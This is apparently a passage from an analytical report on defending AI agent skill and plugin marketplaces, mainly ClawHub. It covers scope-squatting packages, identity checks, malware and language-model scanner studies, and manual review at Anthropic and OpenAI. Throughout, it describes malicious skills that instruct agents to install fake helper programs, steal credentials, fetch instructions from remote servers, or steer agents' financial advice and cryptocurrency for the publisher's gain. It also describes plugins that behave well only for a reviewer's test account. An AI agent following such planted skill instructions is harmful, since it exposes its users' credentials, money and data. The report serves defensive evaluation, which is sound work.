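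The larger gap is that trusted publishing covers only ClawHub's packages. OpenClaw's ready-made workflow for skills still uses a stored token, even though ClawHavoc consisted entirely of skills.

### The packages that borrowed OpenClaw's name

In a plugin name such as @openclaw/dronzer, @openclaw is the owner's namespace, which ClawHub calls a scope. OpenClaw's publishing guide requires the scope to match the account that publishes the package, so only someone with access to the openclaw account should be able to publish that plugin.

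In June 2026, the firm Manifold Security found 23 packages that broke this rule. All used the scope @openclaw or @clawhub but belonged to unrelated accounts. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports that ClawHub's catalogue then held 1,508 packages, 557 of them with a scope. These packages run code and are not skills, though the overlapping terms make the two easy to confuse.

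HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes* lists plugins with official-sounding names, including @openclaw/security-gate, @openclaw/fiat-wallet and connectors for services such as Zulip and WeWork. Some could make payments or export the agent's configuration. The plugins came from 15 accounts, two of which had published five each.

Manifold reviewed all 23 packages by hand and found no malicious code. Some of the publishers may have thought the prefix meant "made for OpenClaw". ClawHub's scanner had labelled six suspicious and 17 clean, including security-gate. A scanner that checks only what a package does can't detect that a harmless package uses someone else's name. The danger was that a publisher could add malicious code later, after people had installed the package believing it came from OpenClaw.

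ClawHub had the right naming rule but did not apply it to the whole catalogue. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that the official scopes were not reserved for every package already published. This suggests that at least some of the 23 plugins were published before the rule was effectively enforced. A marketplace that introduces a naming rule therefore has to check its old listings too. On ClawHub, a program could have compared 557 prefixes with the names of the accounts behind them in seconds.

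The count of 23 covers only OpenClaw's own two names. The number of packages that used another company's name without permission is unknown. The other 951 packages had no scope, so users had to check the publishing account to see who was responsible.

Manifold reported the problem on 17 June through GitHub's security advisory channel. By 19 June, according to HEAL Security, ClawHub had unlisted all 23 packages and added a formal process for name disputes.

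OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* explains how someone can claim a name on ClawHub that they believe belongs to them. They open a public request on GitHub with evidence, such as control of the matching web domain, a project's release history or ownership of the same name on npm. Staff can transfer the name, reserve it, hide the listing or refuse the request. They weigh existing use and the effect on users as well as the evidence, so a trademark owner won't necessarily get the name. The process suits disputes in which two projects may both have honest claims to a name, but it is slow to stop impersonation because the rightful owner has to notice the problem first.

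ClawHub also stops publishers from using topic labels to give themselves credentials. Publishers can add up to five labels to a skill, but the system rejects 16 words, including "verified", "official", "certified" and "trusted-publisher". It standardises each label before checking it, so changing the capitals doesn't get around the ban. If a publisher writes "officially verified" in the skill's description instead, ClawHub relies partly on users to report it as misleading.

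### Android's experiment with compulsory identity

No agent marketplace has published figures on how much identity checks reduce malware. The closest comparison is Android, where Google is extending its own store's identity verification requirement to nearly every app.

In 2023, Google began requiring new organisation accounts on its Play store to supply a D-U-N-S number, which the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet issues to registered businesses. It also began verifying existing developers in stages. In August 2025 it announced that it would extend developer verification to apps from outside Play. Under this plan, phones with Google's services block ordinary installation of an app unless a verified developer has registered it. Google scheduled the start for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027.

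In support of the plan, Google said it had found more than 50 times as much malware from internet sources outside Play as in apps available on Play. The figure shows that Play is safer than the open internet, but not how much of the difference comes from knowing developers' names. Google also scans and reviews apps on Play, which gives people who want to distribute malware good reason to avoid it.

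Google's annual totals for Play offer a rough before-and-after comparison:

| Year | Apps blocked for breaking Play's rules | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.43 million | 173,000 |
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |

Account bans fell by about three quarters between 2023 and 2025, while blocked apps fell by only 23%. If verification made replacement accounts harder to get, attackers would have fewer accounts and use each one more, which would produce roughly this pattern. But Google made other changes in the same period, including a rule from November 2023 that new personal accounts must test an app with 20 people for two weeks before releasing it. The number of bans in 2023 was also unusually high, which makes the later fall look steeper. The figures are encouraging for identity checks, but we can't tell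 from them how much of the fall the checks caused.

Google can also enforce its rule on the phone itself, but ClawHub controls only its own catalogue, and OpenClaw users can install skills from almost anywhere. If ClawHub required publishers to show a passport, some attackers would move to registries that list any skill found on GitHub. The requirement would still protect people who use only ClawHub, but the total number of attacks might fall by much less than the number through ClawHub.

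### Verified badges and bought identities

Microsoft's marketplace for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, puts a blue tick beside the names of publishers who have proved they control a web domain. The domain must also be at least six months old, and the publisher must have had an extension listed for at least that long. These requirements make the tick harder to get quickly, but it is still only a domain check. Researchers at Aqua Security pointed out in 2023 that a publisher could buy any domain and use it to qualify.

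In 2025, OX Security showed that the tick could appear on an extension its apparent publisher had never made. The researchers copied the identifying values from a verified extension into a malicious one, and the editor still displayed the tick when they installed the file directly. The method worked only for files from outside the marketplace, because Microsoft's signature check would have stopped it there. An agent that displays a verified label should therefore base it on a signature over the plugin's files and remove it when the files no longer match.

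Some verified publishers are malicious. Koi reported in December 2025 on a group that had run ordinary browser extensions for years before turning several of them into spyware. Google had labelled one of them, Clean Master, as both verified and featured. The same month, the Apple-security firm Jamf found a Mac password stealer that carried a valid Apple developer signature and had passed Apple's automated malware check. Apple cancelled the certificate after Jamf reported it.

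Criminals can also buy an identity. In 2018 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future described sellers who obtained software-signing certificates to order, charging $295 to $1,599. The certificates were in the names of real companies, which probably didn't know. In 2023 Kaspersky, an antivirus company, found Google Play developer accounts on sale for $60 to $200. These are asking prices from before Google made its checks stricter, so they are only a rough guide to what a verified identity costs an attacker now.

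### Whether bans last

The best argument for verifying identity is that it makes bans more effective. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block. OpenClaw banned the accounts that published them, but because ClawHub requires only a GitHub login, the people behind those accounts lost little else.

Google has had the same problem on a larger scale. In a 2024 lawsuit, it accused two developers in China and Hong Kong of publishing at least 87 fraudulent investment apps on Google Play over several years. According to Google, they lied about their identities and locations and kept uploading new apps as it removed the old ones.

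A passport meets Douceur's condition for a useful test, because one person can't easily use it to pass as a hundred people. Requiring one could make bulk uploading much more expensive. At $200 for each verified account, the 12 accounts behind ClawHavoc would have cost $2,400, compared with $24 for aged GitHub accounts. If ClawHub had also banned each account after ten malicious listings, the attackers would have needed to find sellers for 119 accounts and pay $23,800. The requirement would add only $200 for an attacker who needs a single successful listing.

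These sums hold only if the marketplace verifies every publisher and can recognise a banned one who comes back. If verification is optional, an attacker can skip it and publish as an ordinary user. Many operators hire an outside company to inspect documents and receive only a pass or fail result from it. A banned publisher can then open a new account, show the same passport and pass again. To prevent this, the operator or its contractor has to keep a record that identifies the document.

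Companies are harder to limit than people because one person can form many of them, and forming one in Wyoming costs about $100. A marketplace that accepts business verification therefore needs to identify who controls each company, or a banned publisher can return under a new company.

Requiring a real name may also deter people who fear prosecution. It works best on people a court can reach, and least on a foreign criminal group using someone else's passport. It could matter more to borderline publishers who have careers to protect and are considering collecting slightly more user data than they disclose in the listing.

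Identity checks provide no evidence about the code. Google compares developer verification to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from bag screening. An honest developer with a verified passport can write a skill that accidentally leaks passwords, and a criminal with no record passes the check the first time. Identity verification is most useful after someone has found a bad plugin, when the operator wants to remove everything else from the same publisher and keep that person from returning.

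### Objections and possible answers

Privacy is the most serious objection to identity checks. A marketplace that collects passports becomes a valuable target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained government-ID photos of about 70,000 users through a customer-service contractor. Some developers, such as those who write tools for getting around censorship, risk more than fraud if their identities leak.

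An operator can reduce the danger by storing less data. The verification company could delete the images and keep only a code computed from the document number with a secret key. The same document would always produce the same code, so a banned publisher couldn't use that document again. Without the secret key, a thief could recover the document numbers from the codes by trying every possible number, because the numbers are short. This method doesn't catch someone who verifies first with a passport and then with a driving licence, but it limits that person to a few accounts.

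The operator also doesn't have to publish what it has verified, so it could know a developer's legal name and show only a pseudonym. Even lighter checks can expose people if the operator is careless about what it publishes. MCP Registry's *Terms of service* warns publishers that their GitHub username or domain name may become public, and that other catalogues may combine it with other information. ClawHub handles name disputes in public, but OpenClaw tells claimants to leave out identity documents and offers a private channel for sensitive evidence.

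Pseudonymous developers object that even a private check requires them to trust the operator, and many people have maintained good open-source software for years without giving a legal name. For them, proving control of a long-standing domain or repository is a reasonable alternative. It shows users that the plugin comes from the same source as software they already rely on, which is often what they want to know. However, it is much less effective than an identity check for enforcing bans.

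Document checks can also exclude teenagers, who may not have an accepted document, and whole countries under sanctions. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android software, argued in 2025 that Google's plan to make developers register would end the F-Droid project. F-Droid said it couldn't force developers to register with Google and had no right to register their apps for them.

Google responded to such criticism by adding exceptions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without a government document and share apps with up to 20 devices. Experienced users can still install unverified apps after going through a set of warnings and waiting a day. The delay is meant to stop scammers who talk a victim through an installation over the phone.

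Limiting the reach of unverified publishers would suit a plugin marketplace well. ClawHub, for example, could let them list skills but cap each account at 20 installs in total. A beginner could still share a first skill with friends, but an attacker would need 715 accounts to match the 14,285 downloads that Antiy counted for one ClawHavoc account. However, a good skill from an unknown author couldn't become popular until the author verified their identity, so the marketplace would still need a route for people who can't.

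The checks also take up honest publishers' time. When OpenAI opened submissions for ChatGPT apps, people in the forum thread *ChatGPT App Store is open for submissions* reported that the verification service showed they were finished while OpenAI's own page still prompted them to start. These complaints date from the launch, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The MCP Registry's lighter check has caused trouble too, because its ordinary GitHub login can't currently read a person's role in an organisation. Owners therefore have to publish through an automated workflow or create a special access token.

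A badge can also mislead users into thinking that someone has checked the plugin. There is good evidence that people don't use identity labels as designers hope. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson and colleagues at Google tested what happened when Chrome stopped showing the company name from Extended Validation certificates next to a site's address. People behaved much the same without it, and Chrome then moved the name to a less prominent place. If users don't notice that a label is missing, its absence won't alert them to an impersonator.

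A marketplace can at least make the label accurate. "Controls example.com" is more useful than a tick marked "verified" because users can see what the operator checked and have a name to compare. Blocking an unauthorised @openclaw package at upload is better still, since it also protects people who never read labels.

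## Scanning submissions automatically before they are listed

Marketplaces run scanners, programs that inspect a plugin's contents and label it clean, suspicious or malicious. Scanning is cheap and usually delays honest publishers only briefly. Deciding what to do with the results is difficult, because scanners miss some malicious plugins and wrongly flag many harmless ones.

### Holding a release until the scan finishes

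ClawHub started scanning with VirusTotal in February 2026, after ClawHavoc. At first it published each skill immediately and scanned it afterwards. As OpenClaw described the process, ClawHub packed the skill's files into an archive and computed its hash, a short code that identifies those exact files. ClawHub used VirusTotal's existing verdict for that hash if there was one, and otherwise uploaded the archive for a new scan. It approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. This did not protect people who installed a malicious skill before its scan finished.

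Under the November 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now scans each release before publishing it and holds it as pending until it passes. It doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. It can still publish a release that raises lesser concerns, with a label such as Review or Warn.

The documentation gives no date for the change, but it probably came around the end of May. In mid-May, Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub that had no audit verdict, and by June *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) described checks that a skill must pass before it enters the catalogue.

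Refusing a release when its scan fails to complete is safer for users, but it makes honest publishers depend on the scanners working. Scans can fail even on simple skills. One test case in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* is a single-file skill under 8 kilobytes whose scan timed out on the live service. ClawHub also rejects any skill with compiled Python files, because Tencent's A.I.G scanner can't yet inspect them. That rule is reasonable because publishers can supply the readable source instead.

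npm made a similar change in July. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), scanning usually delays a package by about five minutes, or by 15 minutes or more at busy times. npm can then publish the package, block it or hold it for a person to review. OpenClaw's description of ClawHub's process doesn't mention holding releases for a person.

### What each kind of scanner inspects

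Known-malware matching compares a plugin's files with previously identified malware. VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of dangerous sites. This works well when a skill contains a familiar password stealer, but much less well against new malware or harmful instructions written in ordinary prose. To help with those, VirusTotal added Code Insight, which uses one of Google's Gemini models to read the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md.

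Scanners with fixed rules search the text and code for risky patterns, such as reading stored passwords or running a downloaded program. They are fast and give the same result every time, but it is hard to write rules that account for whether an action makes sense for a particular skill. For example, a rule that flags reading the user's email password would flag both an email tool that needs the password and a program that steals it.

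A language model can compare a skill's instructions and code with its stated purpose. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a model that looks for problems such as hidden instructions and undisclosed behaviour. A.I.G uses an agent that explores the files, lists possible problems and then reviews its list to remove false alarms.

ClawHub passes the scanners' findings to its own system, ClawScan, where another language model gives the final verdict. ClawScan also takes into account the skill's origin and the access it requests. The main test is whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about VirusTotal's current role. One version of its audit page lists VirusTotal as supporting evidence, but the November copy omits it.

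These methods can produce very different results for the same skill. On ClawHub's page for Clawhub Publisher, a publishing tool, all 66 antivirus vendors rate the skill clean and the fixed rules find nothing. The overview still advises users to review the skill before installing it, because it relies on outside packages and uses a key that can publish releases and change who has access to a team.

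### How often scanners flag the same skill

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, collected on 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner labelled it suspicious or malicious. ClawScan's final verdicts were 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share flagged of the 25,504 that ClawScan called suspicious | Share flagged of the 206 that ClawScan called malicious |
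|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Fixed rules | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, only 468 were flagged by all three. VirusTotal and the fixed rules each flagged around 5,000 skills, with an overlap of just 586. About 340 would have overlapped by chance if their flags had been unrelated.

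The paper emphasises that no two scanners overlapped on more than 10.4% of their combined flags. This figure overstates the disagreement for pairs that include SkillSpector, because SkillSpector flagged so many skills that its overlap with VirusTotal couldn't have exceeded 16% even if it had flagged everything VirusTotal did. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the fixed rules flagged.

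Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the scanners checking for different things. VirusTotal mostly finds malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector warns about how much power a skill has and whether its author has disclosed it. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got a SkillSpector risk score of 100 because of the access it needs, but ClawScan called it clean because its author had disclosed what it did. ClawScan labelled a Roku television controller suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill could also take commands through Telegram, which its description didn't make clear.

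The results rule out two simple policies for automatic blocking. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have lost 52.8% of its catalogue. If it had required all three scanners to agree, it would have blocked at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. For the 50 that no scanner flagged, ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as their origin and moderation history.

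The study can't show which scanner was right, because the final verdicts also came from a language model, in nearly all cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some "malicious" verdicts also reflected ClawHub's policies against abusive tools. One was for a browser tool that was openly advertised as getting past websites' bot detection but may not harm the person who installs it. The authors all work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, whose products they were studying.

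### Comparing scanners with human reviewers

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked scanner results against human judgement. They collected ClawHub's listings on 22 June and found 61,990 skills with usable results from VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and a language-model scanner. The scanners' results differed for 23,702 of them, or 38%.

The researchers then sampled 180 skills, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two reviewers with security experience judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They flagged 69 skills and cleared 111.

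The table gives the share of bad skills each scanner caught (its sensitivity) and the share of acceptable skills it wrongly flagged (its false-positive rate). A skill counts as bad if the human reviewers flagged it.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.5% | 50.7% |
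| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 4.6% | 74.8% |

The reviewers flagged anything with a definite concern that warranted human review, including risks to privacy or money. That standard is much broader than "malicious", so these figures don't mean that the fixed rules miss almost four out of five malicious skills. VirusTotal's antivirus engines aren't designed to find most of these concerns. By the same standard, about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still needed review.

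The results also describe a small and unusual part of the catalogue. The 180 skills came from a pool of 276, because the researchers needed skills whose files exactly matched an archive copy from 20 March. This excluded every skill created or updated after that date. The percentages are weighted to represent those 276 skills, so they could be quite different for ClawHub as a whole.

Even so, the audit is a strong argument against blocking every skill that a language model flags. About a third of those flags were wrong, even though reviewers only had to agree that a skill deserved a closer look. Across the whole catalogue, the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. Blocking both groups would remove more than a third of a marketplace's listings.

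### Tests on known malicious skills

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners on 886 skills already labelled malicious and 591 labelled harmless. Of the malicious skills, 243 came from real marketplaces and researchers had built the other 643 for testing. Yang and colleagues ran each language-model scanner with three models, so the results for those scanners are given as ranges below.

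| Scanner | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| A.I.G | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with a language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Skill-vetter, a set of review instructions for a coding agent, had the best overall result, though no marketplace in the study used it. With the open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. ClawHub's fixed rules flagged no harmless skills, so they are safe to use for automatic blocking, but they missed more than 90% of malicious ones.

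Ordinary access to passwords and settings caused 36% of the false alarms that the researchers examined. For example, a scanner flagged a phone-call skill called clawcall for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is the normal use of such a key.

When language-model scanners missed a malicious skill, they had often detected the harmful part. Depending on the scanner, 64% to 90% of misses happened because the scanner rated the problem's severity too low or dismissed it during review. This suggests that better instructions could help, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for skill-vetter. In one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 out of 150 harmless skills, and missed attacks fell from about 11 to 6 out of 150. On skills the researchers hadn't used to develop the changes, the new version still missed about 32 of 154 malicious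 skills with GPT-5.4 and 114 with Qwen3.6.

Language-model scanners can also change their verdicts when nothing else has changed. Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector and A.I.G three times each with Qwen3.6. On the least stable set of skills, SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts for 57% of skills and A.I.G for 64%. On the other sets, the figures were 12–42% for SkillSpector and 11–32% for A.I.G. A marketplace should therefore at least repeat a scan before blocking a release, because the result of a single run depends partly on chance.

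Repeating scans is affordable with a cheap model. One A.I.G scan cost about half a cent with Qwen3.6 and 55 cents with GPT-5.4, so scanning 10,000 submissions would cost about $47 or $5,500, respectively. GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate overall.

Experts also disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. They judged 34 harmless and the other 28 either risky without malicious intent or too unclear to classify. Any marketplace that blocks submissions automatically will therefore need a way to handle disputes, even if its scanner is very good.

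### Why the choice of test matters

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger test, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub, took 27 from existing scanners' test files, and generated the other 3,214 with a language model. They ran each generated skill with an agent in a sandbox and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended attack.

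| Scanner | Sensitivity, all malicious skills | Sensitivity, the 703 real ones | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 98.4% | – | 937 of 4,000 (23.4%) |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 of 4,000 (36.6%) |
| A.I.G | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 of 4,000 (15.5%) |
| Snyk's scanner | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 of 4,000 (2.1%) |
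| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 of 4,000 (0.1%) |

VirusTotal looks poor on the full set and excellent on the real skills because the real skills were very similar to one another. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and when Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills, 193 remained. Most of the real skills told the user or agent to install a fake helper program, as in ClawHavoc. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware this way, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly.

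VirusTotal's 87.9% may also overstate how well it would do on new uploads. Guo and colleagues collected skills that others had already reported, so antivirus companies had had time to learn to recognise the malware, whereas a marketplace has to judge a skill on the day it arrives.

The very low false-positive rate calls for similar caution. The 4,000 harmless skills were ClawHub's most downloaded, and the researchers treated them as harmless partly because they had passed ClawHub's screening. VirusTotal was part of that screening, so the sample probably already excluded some harmless skills that VirusTotal would wrongly flag. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, which counted "suspicious" labels and used human reviewers, VirusTotal's false-positive rate was 15.5%.

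Combining tools doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for ordinary software packages with tools that detect hostile instructions to language models, and counted a skill as flagged if either tool flagged it. Several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

### Malicious skills that ClawHub's scanners missed

ClawHub relied mainly on VirusTotal and ClawScan for defence between February and May 2026, when it failed to block the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found. Two of these, the skills from 17 May that copied ClawHavoc's prerequisite trick, posed as trading assistants. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, although ClawHavoc had prompted ClawHub to start scanning.

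Another skill delivered malware from the original ClawHavoc servers. The security company JFrog had publicly identified it in March, but people could still download it from ClawHub in mid-May. ClawHub could have found it by checking published research as well as scanning the files.

The other two skills made money for their publishers without installing malware. One was presented as a source of advice on banks and investments but steered users to products through the publisher's referral links. The other used agents' cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit from a new token. An antivirus engine has little to detect in either, because the harm comes from how the publisher uses the agent's advice or the user's money.

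The five examples show that scanners can miss even a familiar type of attack. Unit 42 didn't report how many malicious skills the scanners had caught, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often they failed. Attackers also adapt to scanners, so a marketplace has to keep testing and updating its own.

### When to block automatically

A flagged submission is much less likely to be malicious when malicious submissions are rare. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 submissions and its scanner has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The table uses the lowest and highest of the three prevalence estimates compared earlier, 0.16% from Liu and colleagues and 11.9% from Koi.

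| | If 0.16% are malicious | If 11.9% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious submissions | 16 | 1,190 |
| Malicious submissions flagged | 13 | 952 |
| Malicious submissions missed | 3 | 238 |
| Harmless submissions flagged | 499 | 440 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.5% | 68% |

If p is the share of submissions that are malicious, s is the scanner's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate, the share of flagged submissions that are malicious is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

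Automatic blocking would stop about 39 harmless releases for every malicious one at the lower prevalence, and roughly one harmless release for every two malicious ones at the higher prevalence. The higher-prevalence ratio could be acceptable for a few days during an attack like ClawHavoc, especially if the marketplace only delayed the flagged releases, but blocking would be harsh as a permanent rule even at that ratio.

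The same arithmetic explains why a scanner can look much better in tests than in use. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 60% of the skills were malicious, and 96% of skill-vetter's flags with Qwen3.6 were right. If 0.16% of submissions were malicious, only about 2.3% of its flags would be right at the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

At that prevalence, a scanner with 80% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about one in 7,000 for 90% of its flags to be correct. None of these studies is large enough to establish a rate that low. ClawHub's fixed rules flagged none of 591 harmless skills, but a scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would also flag none of them about one time in 20.

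A marketplace can still block submissions automatically when fewer than 90% of its flags are right. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly block only about ten of the 10,000 submissions, and staff could correct those if publishers appealed. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense for narrow evidence, such as a match with known malware.

Broader warnings from language models are wrong too often to justify blocking a release automatically, and too common to help users much if the marketplace simply displays them. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's results for 84,560 skills on ClawHub and found that it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. Most users would probably learn to ignore such frequent warnings.

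These warnings are better used to decide which releases a person should check before publication. In the low-prevalence example, reviewers would have to check 512 of the 10,000 submissions to find 13 malicious ones. Only three of the 9,488 submissions that skipped review would be malicious.

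## Reviewing plugins by hand and listing only approved ones

Having a person check flagged releases is a partial form of curated review. In full curated review, the operator must approve every plugin before listing it. Apple has run its App Store this way since 2008, and Anthropic and OpenAI use parts of the method in their plugin directories.

### The steps of a review

A reviewer needs some information that isn't in a plugin's files. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a publisher whose plugin connects to an MCP server must supply a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin in use and eight test cases. Five describe requests the plugin should carry out, with the tools it should use and the expected result. The other three describe requests it should turn down. For a plugin that finds receipts in a user's email and fills in expense claims, one of those might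 be a request to pay the claim.

Anthropic asks publishers whether their plugin stores personal data, how long it keeps the data and whether it sends any to outside services. If the expenses plugin turns out to send receipts to a service that the publisher didn't declare, the reviewer can reject it for the false answer without proving that the publisher meant harm.

Automated checks then sort the submissions. Anthropic's checks can pass a version, fail it or hold it for a reviewer to read. OpenAI makes publishers fix certain errors before they submit but lets them send less serious findings to the review team. OpenAI says its scans of bundled skills can take up to two hours. It also rejects any package that contains hooks, which run commands automatically, before it reaches reviewers. Older catalogues also run automated checks before human review. According to QGIS's *Security Scanning*,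 the free mapping program's plugin site prevents anyone from downloading or approving a version with a critical finding until the publisher uploads a clean one.

Next, the reviewer compares the plugin's stated purpose with the access it requests. The expenses plugin needs to read email, but it has no obvious reason to send or delete any. The reviewer can only make this comparison if the publisher has separated those powers. Anthropic therefore rejects any MCP tool that can both read and change data. The separation also affects users, because Claude can run a tool marked read-only without asking for confirmation each time, but always asks before running one marked destructive. A publisher could avoid the confirmation request by marking a deleting tool as read-only, so someone has to check that the mark matches what the tool does.

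OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* likewise forbid general-purpose tools that can run operations the publisher hasn't listed individually for review. Anthropic's directory policy bans plugins that direct Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere. That would rule out the Moltbook skill described earlier, which fetched instructions from a server every few hours.

In a test run, the reviewer signs in with the test account, tries the supplied test cases and compares the results with what the publisher promised. But the publisher chose the cases and can recognise the account, so a malicious plugin could behave well when that account is in use. A careful reviewer would add unannounced tests, such as planting a fake password in the inbox and watching whether it leaves the machine.

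The reviewer then approves the plugin or gives a reason for refusing it. At Anthropic, a refusal stops one version, while a rejection stops the whole submission until the publisher resubmits it. Publishers can appeal each decision once. OpenAI emails its reasons, and publishers appeal by replying.

Updates go through much of this again. Anthropic keeps the old version live until it publishes the new one, and if a new version fails the security scan, later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. When a publisher changes a skill, OpenAI requires a new package and a new review. MCP servers run on the publisher's machines, so OpenAI instead scans them daily and lets eligible changes go live without a new submission. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, OpenAI keeps using the tool's previously approved description. However, a publisher can change a tool's code without changing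 its description, and a scan of descriptions wouldn't detect that.

### What a person can judge

Language-model scanners already read a plugin's files and compare them with its purpose. A human reviewer's main advantage is the ability to get evidence from outside the package. The reviewer can ask the publisher why an expenses plugin needs to send email, check the answer with the company named on the listing, and pause the review until someone replies.

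Manual review helps most when the harm depends on the publisher's motives. Unit 42 described a skill that contained no malware but steered users to financial products through referral links. A reviewer could have asked who paid the publisher and whether the listing disclosed it. Reviewers can also clear harmless plugins that scanners flag. For example, a reviewer could have settled the false alarm over the phone-call skill clawcall in a minute by reading the documentation of the service it uses.

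People are worse than software at finding small changes in long files. A tired reviewer could easily miss the three lines that an attacker added to the copied presentation skill, but a program that compared the copy with the original would find them at once. Reviewers therefore need tools that show them what changed, which addresses a plugin contacts and which permissions it requests.

Experts also disagree with one another, as they did over many of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had classed as malicious. A marketplace can reduce the problem by having two people judge the hardest cases separately, though this doubles the work of reviewing those cases.

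### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic lists remote MCP servers as connectors. It scans every submitted connector automatically and labels it Community by default. An automated assessment then selects connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users for a slower review, in which people test each tool. Connectors that pass get the Verified label, which publishers can't apply for.

OpenAI's review team considers each plugin submission before publication. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* also describes an "OpenAI Verified" badge, for which the company works with developers it selects.

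| Label | What the operator has checked | What it leaves to users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Community connector | Compliance with its policy, by automatic scan | Whether to trust the developer |
| Anthropic, Verified connector | Compliance, and whether each tool works | Security, and any later change to the tools |
| OpenAI Verified plugin | Quality, reliability and usefulness | Their organisation's own privacy and security review |

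Anthropic writes that verification "isn't a security audit", and OpenAI warns organisations that its badge doesn't replace their own checks. These badges mainly show that a plugin works, but "verified" suggests to most people that it is also safe.

It is less clear how closely people examine Anthropic's packaged plugins, which can combine skills, connectors and hooks. A reviewer normally publishes each version, but in its instructions Anthropic promises a reading only for versions that its scan has held. Its page for people browsing plugins mentions only "basic automated review" for ordinary submissions and additional review for those with a badge. A person has therefore normally approved an ordinary plugin's release, but may not have read the plugin.

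### The report about Anthropic's malware scan

Anthropic runs a security scan on every plugin submitted to its public directory, whichever plan the eventual user has. It checks plugins that people upload within their own organisation for malware only if the organisation pays for the Enterprise plan. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (23 November 2026) wrongly claimed that this restriction applies to all of Claude's add-ons.

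Anthropic scans the plugins in its own directory, including those that a small company on the cheaper Team plan installs. But if an employee on that plan downloads a skill from ClawHub and uploads it for colleagues, Anthropic doesn't scan it, because only Enterprise plans include the scan of uploads, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Novaknown reports that Enterprise has a 20-seat minimum, so a company of ten would have to pay for ten seats it doesn't need.

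Novaknown also points out that administrators on the Team plan can see the names of the skills employees create but not the files. This makes it hard for them to follow Anthropic's advice to audit skills thoroughly. A company on this plan can turn off user-created skills, or have one person read each skill before anyone shares it.

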